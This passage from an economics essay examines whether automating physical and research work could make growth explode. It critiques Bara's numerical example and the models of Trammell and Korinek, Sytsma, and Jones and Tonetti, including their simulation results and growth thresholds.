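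Bara also gives a numerical example in which machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Those dates mean little because they depend on two unrealistic assumptions. The first is a workforce equivalent to only 500,000 full-time workers; using the world's several billion would delay both dates by more than 40 years. The second is that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. At that ratio, a single robot would need a hundred or more of today's AI chips, whereas the models that already fold laundry can run on one or a few. Robots seem to be limited much more by data and reliability than by compute.

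### Automation that speeds up invention

In the second loop, better technology raises output, which funds more automated research, which improves technology further. Whether growth accelerates depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to improve technology by 1% a year. At that rate, a 1% improvement in technology that raises research effort by 1% leads to a further improvement of only a third of a percent, and then a ninth. With 1% population growth, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

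The second loop becomes much stronger when machines also do most of the production. If σ is 1 and machines do all the research, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that growth explodes once the capital share in production exceeds two thirds. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 0.6 for the return to research, instead of one third, which would lower the threshold to 40%, slightly below the capital share in American private business today. These thresholds suggest that physical automation could be worth much more if AI also automates research. But they depend on σ being 1, because otherwise the capital share falls as machines multiply.

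Research also needs physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that compressing a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, which they think AI could supply. They acknowledge that experiments and a shortage of physical labour would slow progress, but argue that fields needing few experiments could raise the average rate of progress. That argument is weak if technologies depend on one another, because advances in mathematics can't substitute for physical work such as construction. Narrow laboratory robots that prepare samples and run tests could therefore speed up invention without generating any ideas.

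In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work would matter more than automating research. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of American labour productivity growth since 1988, while additional capital per worker accounted for about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The other eight included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

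Erdil and Barnett's figures are a good reason to expect large gains from broad automation, including physical automation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a huge increase in research, because no economy has had one. Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to replace a wide range of ordinary workers before it took over research. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, which makes that prediction look less secure. Automation of physical work is even further behind than they expected, so physical work is more likely to hold research back.

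Machines can also improve by working. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data that helps automate more tasks. It shows that growth can become explosive even if the extra data has steeply diminishing returns. For example, if each tenfold rise in output makes capital only 26% more productive and the investment rate is constant, the growth rate of capital still keeps rising, so output eventually explodes. A fleet of robots that learn from their own mistakes might produce this kind of loop. However, the result assumes that enough data will eventually automate every task, and data from picking parcels can't automate plumbing.

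### What the simulations predict

Two sets of simulations quantify these loops. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a "Tool World" of narrow assistants with an "Agent World" in which AI can replace people entirely. Tools make each human researcher 10–90% more productive but never work alone. Agents replace workers and researchers, and their number grows with investment in computing hardware. Each agent does as much ordinary work as one to ten people.

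Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025–2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

| Scenario | Average growth (% a year) | Median growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional AI | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tool World | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Agent World | 5.8 | 4.6 |

By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average, and in about 2% of runs Tool World ends up slightly ahead.

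Narrow systems seem to hardly matter in this comparison largely because of Sytsma's assumptions. In Tool World, tools can't replace workers in production, so a driverless truck or a warehouse-picking robot doesn't count as a tool. Such machines don't fit Agent World either, where machines can do everything people can. If specialised machines took over half of all non-cognitive work within ten years, rough estimates from Anthropic's model imply that growth would be one to two percentage points higher each year of that decade, several times the gain in Tool World.

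Jones and Tonetti's simulations are more relevant because machines in their model take over tasks gradually. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, so both loops run together. In the first version, machines improve at a given task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would be with growth steady at 2%.

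In the second version, every kind of machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model breaks down when growth becomes this fast.

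Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly the loops reinforce each other, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ. At σ = 0.3 it is roughly

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × share of remaining tasks automated each year)/3%

The 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people improve, and the 3% is initial growth in total output. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1, which requires an automation rate above about 1.75% a year. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate is 1.7%, so the forecast is extremely sensitive to the task count they got from ChatGPT. Their fuller calculation puts Φ at 0.95, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very distant future. If the true automation rate were half as high and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth would be only 1.3% a year.

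The forecast for the next few decades is more reliable, because growth accelerates slowly whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1. A fast acceleration requires machines in general to improve as quickly as computers have. Robot control software might improve that quickly, but robot prices have fallen by only about 3% a year, and motors, gears and steel don't improve as fast as chips. Unless cheaper software changes that, physical automation looks closer to Jones and Tonetti's slow case than to their fast one.
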